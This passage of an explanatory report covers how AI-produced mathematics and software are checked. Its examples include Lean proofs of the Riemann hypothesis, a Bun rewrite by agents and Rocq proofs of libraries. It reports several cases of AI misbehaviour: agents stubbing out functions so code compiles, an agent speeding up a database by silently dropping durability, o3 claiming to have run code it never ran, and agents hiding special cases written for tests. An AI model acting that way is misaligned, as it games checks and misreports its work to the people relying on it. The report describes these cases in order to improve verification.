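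The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in the proof. Their joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), applies four criteria that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had set out on his blog eight days before the announcement:

1. The formal statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The library compiles.
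3. The library proves that exact statement.
4. The proof is valid and does not exploit a fault in Lean.

For the statement, the communities relied on Mathlib's definition, which Alpöge did not write and which experts in Lean and number theory had already examined. It applies to every complex number *s*:

if ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* ≠ 1, and *s* is not −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of *s* is 1/2

The excluded negative even numbers are the well-understood zeros. The zeta function has no ordinary value at 1, but a Lean function must return a value for every input, so the definition excludes 1 too. A person who knows the hypothesis can read this definition in a minute, but the zeta function's separate definition also has to be right.

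The communities then had to confirm that the theorem at the end of the 17 million lines was this one. They wrote a challenge file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib, so nothing in Alpöge's library could alter its meaning. Two independent tools, comparator and the compare mode of a checker called con-leche, confirmed that the statement matches the theorem.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT published the most detailed record of the technical checks, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The table lists its main results as of the evening of 20 November.

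| Check | Fault it could reveal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compile every module | Broken or missing code | All 175,187 modules compiled without errors |
| List the axioms | Gaps and hidden assumptions | Only the three standard axioms |
| Compare Mathlib with the official copy | An altered library | All 8,322 Mathlib files identical |
| Replay every module through Lean's kernel | Theorems added without a check | All 175,187 accepted |
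| Compare the statements using con-leche | A different theorem under the same name | All five main theorems matched |
| Run nanoda on the exported proof | Bugs in Lean's kernel | Accepted in 28 minutes |
| Run con-leche on the exported proof | Bugs in Lean's kernel | Accepted in just over 3 minutes |
| Run lean4lean on every module | Bugs in Lean's kernel | All accepted, five of them after a higher step limit |

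Some runs had not finished by then, including the one that used Lean's own kernel to check the exported proof. The communities' statement reported the next day that this kernel had also accepted the proof.

The earlier versions of con-leche and a similar checker, con-ron, that came with Lean gave no verdict because they did not support one kind of data type in the proof. Sutherland recorded this separately from a rejection. A newer version of con-leche supported the type and accepted the proof.

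The independent checkers mattered here because the library was compiled with Lean 4.33.1, which had a known bug. In September, the security firm Trail of Bits had shown that this version accepted an invalid proof of Fermat's Last Theorem a few lines long (*A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). Lean's developers had fixed the bug in the next version. The theorem itself is true, but acceptance by Lean 4.33.1 alone was no longer enough to show that a proof was valid.

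Con-leche and con-ron give stronger protection than an ordinary second kernel. Each comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is consistent. The proof also guards against a contradiction in Lean's logic, which ordinary kernels would all share. Some trust is still needed, because a program had to check the proof about con-leche, and con-leche depends on a compiler and hardware that could be faulty. But a false proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have had to pass these two checkers as well as several others written in different languages.

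Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so a Claude model helped both to find the proof and to verify it. This would have been a serious weakness if the only evidence had been the agent's report that everything passed, but Sutherland also published the logs, the exported proof and the commands for repeating the checks. By 21 November, dozens of people had compiled the library and obtained the same export file. Rubinstein repeated the main checks at the University of Waterloo, also with Claude Code, and published the scripts (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). According to Xataka, Sutherland told *Scientific American* that the chance of something being amiss was approximately zero.

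A much shorter version followed on 25 November. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, keeping the theorem statements identical. Rubinstein checked it with comparator's strictest setting. Two versions of Lean's kernel and four other checkers, including nanoda, con-leche and con-ron, accepted it after a five-hour run.

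### Verified but not yet understood

None of this explains why the hypothesis is true. In *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University told the Associated Press that he did not yet understand the proof. He expected the argument to satisfy him eventually, because the computer is "way pickier than I am".

Rubinstein has begun writing a guide to the argument in the style of ordinary number theory, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. The 265-page draft of 22 November reduced the Riemann hypothesis to one inequality, and that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proved outright. The readable proof therefore still had large gaps, although the formal proof was complete. Early news reports also mentioned a machine-written draft of more than 250,000 pages, but that figure was a joke for which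 Alpöge later apologised, according to *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (IBTimes Australia, 2026).

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not decided by 4 December whether to give Alpöge the prize, according to *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026). Forshaw reports that the uncertainty concerns Claude's part in the work. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, welcomed the announcement as one of "historic significance", but told the BBC that the prize rules dated from "a pre-AI era". An award would also have to wait until the institute completes its official verification.

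Mathematicians had understood a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for three decades before a model formalised one. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that an internal model had written a complete Lean proof in 11 days, with only occasional high-level guidance from people. Andrew Wiles's original proof had 129 pages. The formal one has 13 million lines and uses about 29,500 theorems that the model proved along the way, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* (2026).

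The 11 days do not include several earlier attempts, which supplied about 7% of the final proof's substantive lines. Even so, Buzzard had planned to spend five years on a project he was leading to do the same job by hand. He confirmed that the result assumes nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics, and said that such machine-written proofs had become robust enough for others to build on. Nobody seriously doubted the theorem, so the main benefit is the large body of checked mathematics on which it rests.

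### When the formal proof and the paper differ

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Clay Institute's prize problems asks whether a smooth flow that obeys them can break down in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI announced its best-known result, a proof that this can happen. The company posted a paper and a Lean library that it described as a formalisation of the paper's results, which allowed others to compare the two.

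Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that the library does not verify the paper. They distinguish two tasks called autoformalisation. In one, someone supplies a correct formal statement, and the model has to find any proof that Lean accepts. In the other, the model has to translate every definition, lemma and argument of a text faithfully. Success at the first task does not show that the written proof is right, because the model may have replaced it with a different proof.

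A model asked to translate an argument into Lean may correct errors in it, so Lean's acceptance of the proof does not show that the original argument was valid. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra, a current OpenAI model, a false argument for a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. The argument wrongly factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which gives −1 instead of 1 at *x* = 0. When they asked the model to write the argument as a Lean proof, it found the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and returned a valid proof.

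Their comparison of OpenAI's two proofs found similar differences. One concerns an estimate for functions *F* that repeat in two directions. Let *N* be differentiation in a certain fixed direction and *N*⁻¹ the operation that undoes it. Let ‖*F*‖ with a subscript *r* be the largest value reached by *F* or any of its derivatives up to order *r*. The two versions are

paper: ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *C*ₘ ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₄

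Lean: ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *K*ₘ ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₅

where *C*ₘ and *K*ₘ are constants that do not depend on *F*. The Lean version needs control of one more derivative of *F*, so it is a weaker result.

The reason is how each proof adds up waves. A function of this kind is a sum of waves, one for each frequency *k*. If the derivatives of *F* up to order *r* are bounded, the size of each wave is at most about |*k*|⁻ʳ. Applying *N*⁻¹ can multiply that size by up to about |*k*|, and taking *m* derivatives multiplies it by about |*k*|ᵐ. The paper takes *r* = *m* + 4, so each wave contributes at most about |*k*|⁻³. This is enough because in two dimensions the sum over all frequencies is finite whenever the power is below −2. The Lean proof reuses a less efficient auxiliary result and ends up with |*k*|⁻⁴, which requires *r* = *m* + 5.

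Both estimates follow from this reasoning, so the mismatch is not evidence of an error in the paper. The formal proof is also unaffected, because it uses its own version consistently. But Lean never checked the estimate as printed, so a mathematician who wants to use it elsewhere has to rely on the paper's argument.

The paper and the Lean library differ more substantially in how they bound the effect of pressure near the edge of a large region. The paper's bound uses one quantity, while the library's uses two and a different argument, and the two bounds are hard to compare. Because the formal proof reaches the final theorem by a different route here, Lean's acceptance of it provides little evidence that the written argument is correct.

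Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code proves the theorem it states, and they explicitly make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct. Their objection applies only to the paper, which they think needs the same peer review as any other.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than any computational problem, including deciding whether a program stops. Like Rice's theorem, this result rules out a method that works for every text, but an expert, or a model that points to particular lines, can still compare one paper with one library. When they asked GPT-6 Astra about the estimate, it identified the extra derivative in under four minutes, and they then traced the difference through the code themselves.

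*Kaplansky's conjectures fail for torsion-free hyperbolic groups in positive characteristic* (2026) includes a table that matches its statements with theorems in its Lean library and notes where they differ, so readers can see which printed statements Lean has checked. The main theorem is formalised as stated. In one supporting lemma, the formal version requires each point of a network to have at least 7 connections, where the paper requires 5. The difference is harmless because every network the paper uses meets the stricter requirement. Another lemma has no formal version because the Lean proof does not need it.

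### When people dispute what a theorem answers

Mathematicians also disagree about whether OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem answers the original question, according to Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* (2026). De Moura, interviewed for the article, says that members of the Lean community ran the proof through checkers they had built themselves, and that it passed. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI resolved a "forced" version of the problem, in which an outside force acts on the fluid. More checkers cannot settle this disagreement, because they would all confirm the same theorem.

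The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the work a milestone but said only that a major open problem "may finally have been resolved". In December, the Israeli newspaper Globes, citing the BBC, reported that researchers still had less confidence in this proof than in the one for the Riemann hypothesis. Part of the scepticism came from claims that OpenAI had relied on earlier work more than it acknowledged, which has no bearing on whether the theorem is true. Mathlib's vetted statement of the Riemann hypothesis left much less room to argue about what Alpöge had proved.

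OpenAI's counterexample to Connes' rigidity conjecture raised a similar question. A group is an algebraic structure that describes symmetries, and mathematicians can build a von Neumann algebra from any group. Different groups can often produce the same algebra. In 1982, Alain Connes conjectured that this cannot happen for groups with two properties. One, abbreviated ICC, is that every element except the identity has infinitely many conjugates. The other is a form of rigidity called property (T). A counterexample consists of two different groups with both properties and the same algebra.

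On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced such a counterexample, which an internal version of Astra had produced. Nielsen argues that OpenAI's theorem, as stated, does not address the conjecture. If that is right, even a flawless proof of the theorem would leave Connes' question open.

Zhou's *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity* (2026) instead describes OpenAI's construction as an infinite family of distinct ICC groups with property (T) that all have the same algebra. If this description is correct, the construction refutes the conjecture as Connes posed it. The disagreement is therefore about whether OpenAI's groups have the properties that the conjecture requires, which specialists can check directly.

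Zhou also distinguishes the original conjecture from a later version restricted to higher-rank lattices, a more geometric class of groups. A counterexample outside that class leaves the later version open, so the headline "Connes' conjecture is false" is ambiguous.

The paper also contains a separate counterexample to the original conjecture, which Zhou found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, independently of OpenAI's work and at about the same time. If it is correct, the original conjecture is false whether or not Nielsen's objection holds. *Lean Pool* (2026), an archive of formalised mathematics that AI systems maintain, lists the counterexample as a "conditional formalization", meaning that it takes some results as assumptions. Lean's kernel can confirm that the conclusion follows from these assumptions, but people still have to check the assumptions.

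### Results with and without a formal proof

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model and introduced them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors. On the same day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026), OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, an important step towards proving the full Riemann hypothesis.

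When a result has a complete formal proof, a reader only has to examine the statement, the definitions it uses and the list of axioms, because the kernels check the rest. Otherwise, somebody has to follow the whole argument, since a single false lemma can invalidate the conclusion. The Kepler referees spent four years on one proof and still had doubts, so carefully reviewing hundreds of manuscripts would take far more expert time than a journal can usually find.

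Formal proofs reduce the work of refereeing but do not remove it. A manuscript on a specialised question often needs definitions that Mathlib lacks, and an expert has to check these along with the formal statement. This usually takes much less time than refereeing the proof, but it has to be done for each result.

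## Reports from software projects built or checked by coding agents

Few software projects have a vetted statement of correct behavior comparable to Mathlib's formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. An older program that already works, together with its tests, is often the best substitute. Most published reports on projects built or checked by coding agents come from companies that sell models or verification services, or from people who chose to write about a success. The reports are therefore weak evidence of how often an approach works, though they are good evidence that it can.

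### Translating Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. In May 2026, its creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate its 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig to Rust. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reports that the translation took 11 days, with up to 64 copies of the model working at once. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner works for the company whose model he used.

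The main oracle was Bun's own test suite. Bun's developers had written the tests in TypeScript, and the tests run the finished program from outside, so the same suite could check both versions. On Linux, the suite has 60,624 tests, which make almost 1.4 million individual checks.

The Rust compiler was the second oracle, and also a reason for the project. Many of Bun's bugs came from using memory after freeing it, freeing it twice or forgetting to free it. In ordinary Rust code, the compiler rejects the first two mistakes, and automatic cleanup prevents many cases of the third.

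Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig patterns in Rust, and tried the procedure on three files. Agents then translated all 1,448 files. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two looked for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that this stage took about two days. None of the code worked yet, and most of the remaining time was spent making it pass the checks.

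After the agents had untangled the dependencies between parts of the program, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. Some agents dealt with errors by replacing the faulty functions with stubs, which are well formed and so compile, but don't do the functions' work. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the agents stopped writing stubs within a few hours.

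The test suite then found faults in code that the compiler had accepted. In two days of repairs, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version after every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, with no tests deleted or skipped.

The reviewing agents were model judges, but they caught some bugs that the compiler missed. In one case, the Rust code called a C library to close a connection and then immediately freed the connection's memory. The library closes connections later, so it would have used the freed memory and then freed it again. The compiler could not detect this because it doesn't track what a C library does with a pointer. Each reviewer saw only the changed code, without the first agent's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong.

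Every line had two such reviews, yet 19 known regressions got through the reviews and the tests. Sumner's team has since fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently, and he describes four of them.

| Zig version | Rust version | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| An assertion runs the code inside it in every build | Release builds drop the assertion and the code inside it | Live reloading broke in some React projects |
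| A text conversion ignores a leftover odd byte | The conversion stops the program | Reading some UTF-16 text crashed Bun |
| Storage for long filenames grows in blocks of 2,048 | An agent left a placeholder of 64 | The limit fell from 8.4 million names to 270,272, which real projects reached |
| Colour markers disappear before the program inserts a name | The program looks for markers after inserting the name | `oxfmt` appeared on screen as `oxfmtr` |

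The first of these could not appear in a debug build, the version developers use while working, because that build still ran the code inside the assertion.

The suite also had faults. One test required an error message for a configuration file nested 25,000 levels deep, because the Zig parser had run out of memory on it. The Rust parser used less memory and could read the file, so it failed the test. The new version also fixes 128 bugs that Sumner could reproduce in the last Zig release, which had the same kind of test suite. Passing the suite therefore meant roughly that the new version was as good as the old Bun on the behaviour that somebody had thought to test.

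That was still a demanding standard, and there is some outside evidence that the result works. Willison (2026) found 563 Rust source filenames from Bun in the copy of Claude Code on his own computer. This shows that the port is in use in a widely installed product, but he did not measure its bugs.

Sumner monitored the agents for most of the 11 days, changed their instructions when something went wrong, and read much of the Rust code side by side with the Zig. The model usage would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year, but this is an informed guess because nobody tried.

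### A C compiler checked against GCC

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 Claude Opus 4.6 agents wrote a C compiler in 100,000 lines of Rust over two weeks, for just under $20,000. The agents had no earlier version of the compiler to copy, but they had a mature compiler for the same language, which was almost as useful. Carlini is a researcher at Anthropic, which published the account on 5 February 2026 (Willison, 2026, *The Claude C Compiler*).

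At first the agents worked from existing compiler test suites, which had hundreds of independent tests, so each agent could work on a different failure. This stopped working when they tried to compile the Linux kernel, which gave them only one test, whether the kernel started. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's changes.

Carlini solved this by using GCC to locate the faulty files. A script compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with Claude's compiler and the rest with GCC. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the files Claude's compiler had compiled. If it failed, the script switched some of those files to GCC and tried again. With one badly compiled file among 1,024, halving the set of possible files each time would find it in ten builds. Different agents could now look for different bugs. Some faults appeared only when two particular files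 were both compiled with Claude's compiler, so the agents also had to search for such pairs.

This is a form of differential testing that doesn't require comparing outputs. It assumes that GCC compiles each file correctly, and each step tests only whether the assembled kernel runs.

The finished compiler passed 99% of most test suites and could build Linux for three types of processor. It could also build several large programs, including the database PostgreSQL. The checks helped less with requirements they did not measure. Even with every optimisation turned on, the compiler produced slower code than GCC does with none. SpecBench later showed that it also accepted invalid C programs.

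The checks detected one failure that the model could not fix. Linux needs a small piece of 16-bit code to start on common desktop processors, and that code must fit into 32 kilobytes. Claude's compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, and the agents could not shrink it enough, so the compiler calls GCC for that step. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones. Carlini added a system that ran the tests on each change so that agents could no longer submit changes that broke existing code, but he still could not overcome several of the compiler's limitations.

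Carlini wrote none of the compiler's features by hand, and no person supervised the agents as they worked. He put most of his effort into the tests and the environment. He writes that the verifier has to be "nearly perfect, otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem". He looked for good test suites, watched what the agents got wrong and wrote new tests for those mistakes. An expert who understands compilers therefore supplied much of the specification through the tests.

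Chris Lattner, who built the compiler Clang and had no part in the project, reviewed the code for his company Modular. He called it a "competent textbook implementation", comparable to the early work of a strong undergraduate team. Such a review covers design, which test suites do not check.

### Turning fuzz tests into proofs

The Bun and C compiler projects both relied on tests, which check only a sample of a program's behaviour. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a company that specialises in formal verification, reported a much larger attempt to use proofs instead. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

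The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). OSS-Fuzz is a Google project that runs fuzz tests on open-source software. A fuzz test is a short program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to one function of a library, the entry point. A fuzzer keeps generating new strings for the test and reports any that make the library crash or misuse memory.

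RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ*, which relays an account from the magazine *Interesting Engineering*, reports that Claude translated existing fuzz tests into formal specifications and then wrote proofs for 239 entry points. The proofs total about 180 million lines, and a typical one has about 600,000. Rocq, a proof assistant that works on the same principle as Lean, checked each proof against its specification, so nobody had to read them. When Claude found a bug, it repaired the library and wrote a new proof for the repaired version.

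A fuzz test and a proof of this kind ask the same question. The fuzz test asks it of particular inputs, and the proof establishes a statement of the form

for every input *x* that satisfies the assumptions, running the code on *x* does not violate the property

Since the port, Sumner's team has fuzzed all of Bun's parsers, running them 100 billion times. That many runs could cover less than a tenth of the 256⁵, or about 1.1 trillion, possible five-byte inputs. Fuzzers favor inputs likely to expose bugs, so they find far more bugs than this ratio suggests, but they cannot rule out bugs in the inputs they have not tried.

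A proof covers them all by reasoning about one step of the program at a time. Take a simplified decompressor that writes into a buffer of 100 bytes and keeps a counter *r* of the free space. Before it copies *n* bytes, it subtracts *n* from *r*. The proof has to show that

bytes written + *r* = 100

is true at the start, and that if it is true before a step, it is still true afterwards. Every run, on any file, is a sequence of such steps, so the equation then always holds and the program never writes past the end.

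The subtraction is safe only if *n* is at most *r*. If the code checks this first, the proof goes through. Without the check, *r* = 2 and *n* = 3 should give −1, which the counter can't store, so a 64-bit counter wraps round to about 18 quintillion. The program then runs as if it had plenty of space and writes over other data. A prover who tries to complete the argument gets stuck at this step because the code is missing the check, which is the bug.

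One of the bugs Claude found was of this type, a counter that could fall below zero during decompression and cause an out-of-bounds write. Another was in an image decoder and appeared only with an input of almost 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. Fuzzers seldom try inputs that large, because small ones run much faster. A third was an out-of-bounds read that depended on the order in which a program worked with its open files. RBC-Ukraine, which puts the total in the hundreds, also lists a vulnerability in libexpat, a popular library for reading XML, and a logic error that let a user bypass a restriction on loading files. Fuzzers had been running on these libraries for years, so the finds are good evidence that the proofs reached cases the fuzzers had missed.

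### What the proofs assume

Anthropic does not claim that the libraries are free of bugs. The guarantees cover only the properties, inputs and assumptions in each proof, and apply only to single-threaded, statically linked programs for RISC-V processors in a modelled Linux environment.

The proofs cover only single-threaded, statically linked programs. A single-threaded program runs one sequence of instructions at a time, so the proofs do not rule out data races. A statically linked program contains all the library code it uses, while many real programs load some of it when they start. The proofs also depend on the model of Linux matching what the real system does.

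These proofs are about the compiled processor instructions, so unlike proofs about the source code, they don't rely on the compiler to translate it correctly. But most desktop computers, phones and servers use Intel-compatible or ARM processors, and compiling the same library for those produces different instructions, which the proofs don't strictly cover. A memory bug in the source usually appears on every processor, so the repairs are useful even where the proofs don't apply.

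Like the fuzz tests, the specifications cover crashes and memory misuse but not whether the output is correct, so a library that meets them can still decompress a file into the wrong data. Because checking for crashes requires no expected output, Claude could produce specifications for 239 entry points from existing material. People had written the fuzz tests for their own purposes, so the choice of entry points did not depend on Claude's judgement. However, translating the tests into formal statements relied on that judgement, and Rocq cannot check whether a statement matches the fuzz test it came from.

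lean-zip, an AI-written version of the zlib compression library in Lean, has a theorem that does concern the output. In the form that Lean (2026) presents it, the theorem applies to any data, any compression level and any size limit at least as large as the data:

decompress(compress(data, level), limit) = data

This property rules out every bug that would lose or corrupt a user's data between compression and decompression, for files of any length. The original data serves as the expected output, so no person has to supply one.

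Bad software could still satisfy lean-zip's theorem. Two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it, though they would compress nothing. So would a compressor and a decompressor that both used the wrong bit order, a mistake that Luu's agents often made in Zstd. Their errors would cancel, but other programs could not open the files. To rule this out, lean-zip needs either a further theorem about the format or a differential test against an existing zlib program.

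*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) collects several reports of large proofs written with AI help. In one, a group at Microsoft verified about 50 textbook algorithms and data structures in a few weeks, with over 100,000 lines of proof. The paper's author also used Claude Opus 4.6 to prove part of a compiler correct in about 96 hours, when a comparable proof had taken several months by hand. These times are self-reported, but anyone can check the proofs by running them.

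### When the specification leaves something out

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, reported that he had asked Claude Opus 5.5 to use Lean, and sometimes TLA+, to describe Anthropic's software kit for building agents. A couple of short prompts led to 16 changes that fixed bugs and race conditions. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) accepts that the bugs were real but objects to reading the result as proof that the software is correct, because a checked proof covers only the model of the program and the specification that someone chose. The paper argues that as proofs become easier to produce, more of the work lies in deciding what to prove.

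Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in specifications being difficult, but their point is right. Cherny's result contrasts with Luu's experiment, where the agents' TLA+ models led to no repairs. The contrast doesn't show which outcome is typical, because the two used different software and language models, and Cherny was describing a success.

A missing requirement can do harm. In one reported case, a coding agent made a database six times faster by no longer storing data reliably, and the database still passed its tests. Databases normally wait for the disk to confirm that it has stored a record before telling the user the record is safe. This wait takes far longer than the rest of a small write, so removing it is an easy way to gain speed.

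Ordinary tests miss this kind of change. A test that writes a record and reads it back passes, because the record is still in memory. Even a test that kills the database program and restarts it can pass, because the operating system may hold the data and write it to disk later. The record is lost only if the whole machine loses power before that write, so a test has to simulate a power failure. The tests leave out the requirement that a record survive a power failure once the database has confirmed it. A database engineer would take this for granted, so it is easy to omit. An agent told to make the database faster can then do so by breaking the requirement, and the tests will still pass.

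Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a later Anthropic experiment that gives some idea of how much a written requirement helps. The experiment used 21 known logic bugs in four open-source projects, including the database SQLite. A logic bug breaks a rule that the program should follow, often one that nobody wrote down. Claude Mythos 5 received the faulty source code and had to submit an input that triggered the bug. The grader ran each input on the faulty and repaired versions and counted a success if the results differed. In half the trials, the model also received the rule that the bug violated.

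| Method | Bugs found from the code alone | Bugs found with the rule supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the code by an agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal proof of correctness | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with help from the model | 0 | 1 |

The model found nearly everything with the rule, while the best method without it found about half. The comparison overstates what a normal specification would add, because the researchers supplied the one rule they knew the program had broken. A real specification has many rules, most of which the program obeys, and the agent would have to check them all.

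Some of the successes may also come from memory. When asked about the bugs without seeing the code, Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled eight to ten of the ten that were public by the end of 2024. Nine of the 21 bugs were unknown to every model, and Claude Mythos 5.2, the strongest model in the comparison, found five of those from the code alone. It did better on the 12 bugs that some model could recall, finding ten, though the numbers are small.

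Agents can therefore infer many unwritten rules. In separate work on current software, the same review method found a flaw in Caliptra, a design for the part of a chip that decides which firmware to trust. The flaw could have allowed the chip to run unverified firmware. Somebody has to write down any rule that the agent fails to infer. Metz, in *After reinventing maths, can AI fix software bugs?*, adds that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use a program, so even a careful specification will have gaps.

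### Claims about checks that never ran

An oracle can check a model's work only if it runs, and a model can claim to have run a test when it hasn't. In April 2025, the research group Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code when it had no tool for running code. In some conversations it said that it had used a laptop outside the chat.

o3 is now an old model, and its behaviour is no guide to how often current models make such claims. Newer agents usually do have the tools, so a different problem matters more, a report that is true but leaves out what the reader needs. Ghosh's Sonnet and Opus agents, for example, never mentioned their special cases for the tests unless he asked for a report. During the Bun port, an agent that had replaced functions with stubs could have truthfully reported that the code compiled.

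The remedy is to read the tool's own record. When an agent runs a command, the software around the model stores the command, its output and its exit code. The model does not write these, so they remain accurate even when its summary is wrong. A useful record answers four questions:

1. Which command ran?
2. Did it run after the last change to the code?
3. How many tests ran, and how many did it skip?
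4. What was the exit code?

The third question matters because a run with no tests can count as a success. Rust's standard test command can take a word and run only the tests whose names contain it. If the agent misspells the word and no test matches, the command still reports "ok" and returns the exit code for success. A script that checks only the exit code would accept the run.

Before he merged the port, Sumner checked by hand that the system was running the tests and not skipping them. He also published the number of checks made on each platform. The Windows run made about 1.0 million and the Linux run about 1.4 million, so "all tests pass" covered less on Windows.

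The record also has to be kept where the agent can't change it. An agent that can write files can produce one that looks like test output, by mistake or on purpose. Bun's final results came from a separate testing service that ran the suite on its own machines.

### Pull requests, merges and reverts

Individual projects are weak evidence about ordinary work, where many developers use agents for routine changes. He et al. (July 2026) studied 802 developers and found that they opened pull requests (proposed changes that others can review before merging) at 2.09 times the baseline rate. The share of pull requests that were merged and the share later reverted both stayed flat.

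This is better evidence than a success story because it covers many people and nobody selected the projects for their results. It is evidence against the claim that agents mainly produce changes that reviewers throw away. If quality had fallen sharply in ways that people notice, reviewers would probably have merged a smaller share of the changes or reverted a larger share.

If the share of bad changes stays the same while the number of merged changes doubles, the number of bad changes doubles too. A team that used to merge 100 changes a month and revert two would, at the new rate, merge 209 and revert about four. If the same number of people deal with failures, each has twice as many to handle.

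Counting reverts also misses many faults. A revert happens only if somebody notices the problem, traces it to a particular change, and decides to undo that change instead of repairing it. Sumner's team fixed Bun's 19 regressions and kept the port, so a count of reverts would include none of them. A database that loses data only in a power failure might run for months before anyone had a reason to revert the change that caused the fault.

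The merge rate depends on the reviewers as much as on the code. Reviewers with twice as many changes to read may spend less time on each and approve some they would once have rejected, so the rate could stay flat while quality fell. To separate these effects, researchers could ask maintainers to review a random sample of changes from before and after without knowing which is which, as METR did with patches from models and people. Researchers could also count the bugs users report per merged change over the following year.

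## Tasks with no external oracle

For some programs, nobody can write a complete set of expected outputs. Weyuker (1982), in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*, called a program non-testable if it has no oracle or if the oracle is too difficult to use in practice. Many such programs are written to find an answer that nobody knows yet. Others produce more output than anyone could check. A tester may still notice an absurd result but can't confirm that a plausible one is right.

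Much of the other work people now give to language models also lacks an external oracle. An oracle can be missing for several reasons, which call for different substitutes.

### Why an oracle can be missing

Sometimes people don't agree on a specification. Two experienced engineers can disagree about whether a program's design is good because one cares more about speed and the other about simplicity. Peer review has a similar problem. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

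In other cases, a correct answer exists but would take too much computation to find. A complicated chess position has at least one best move, but no computer can follow every continuation to the end of the game. Software can check that a move is legal, and a strong program can win after playing it, but neither shows that the move was best.

The outcome may also arrive too late to be useful. Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli. Anyone can propose it in seconds, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

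Finally, running the check may itself cause harm. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses how developers could find out whether an advanced AI system would cause serious damage if it had the chance. Giving it the chance would test this directly but is too dangerous, so researchers rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models.

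Indirect evidence is hard to combine because the studies may share a mistake, as model judges often do. Ten reassuring studies provide little evidence if they all depend on the same false assumption. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI-written research makes the problem of shared mistakes worse, because copies of one model have the same training.

### Partial oracles

A checker can sometimes show that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one, as Howden's necessity oracles do. One such check uses a metamorphic relation, a rule about how a program's output must change when its input changes in a certain way. For example, if every number in a list changes sign, the median should change sign too:

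median(−*xs*) = −median(*xs*)

Negating every number in a list should negate its median. The function `sorted(xs)[len(xs)//2]` returns 3 for [1, 2, 3, 4], so it should return −3 for [−1, −2, −3, −4]. It returns −2, so it fails the test. The tester doesn't have to specify the correct median, 2.5. A model that has misread the task could therefore use this test to expose its own mistake.

The relation is still a specification, and it would wrongly reject the function if the person wanted the upper middle value. It also accepts many wrong functions, such as one that always returns 0 or one that returns the mean. Adding 10 to every element should add 10 to the median, which rules out the constant 0 but not the mean. In a list of at least three elements, increasing the largest one should leave the median unchanged. This rules out the mean, which rises from 2.5 to 26.5 when [1, 2, 3, 4] becomes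 [1, 2, 3, 100].

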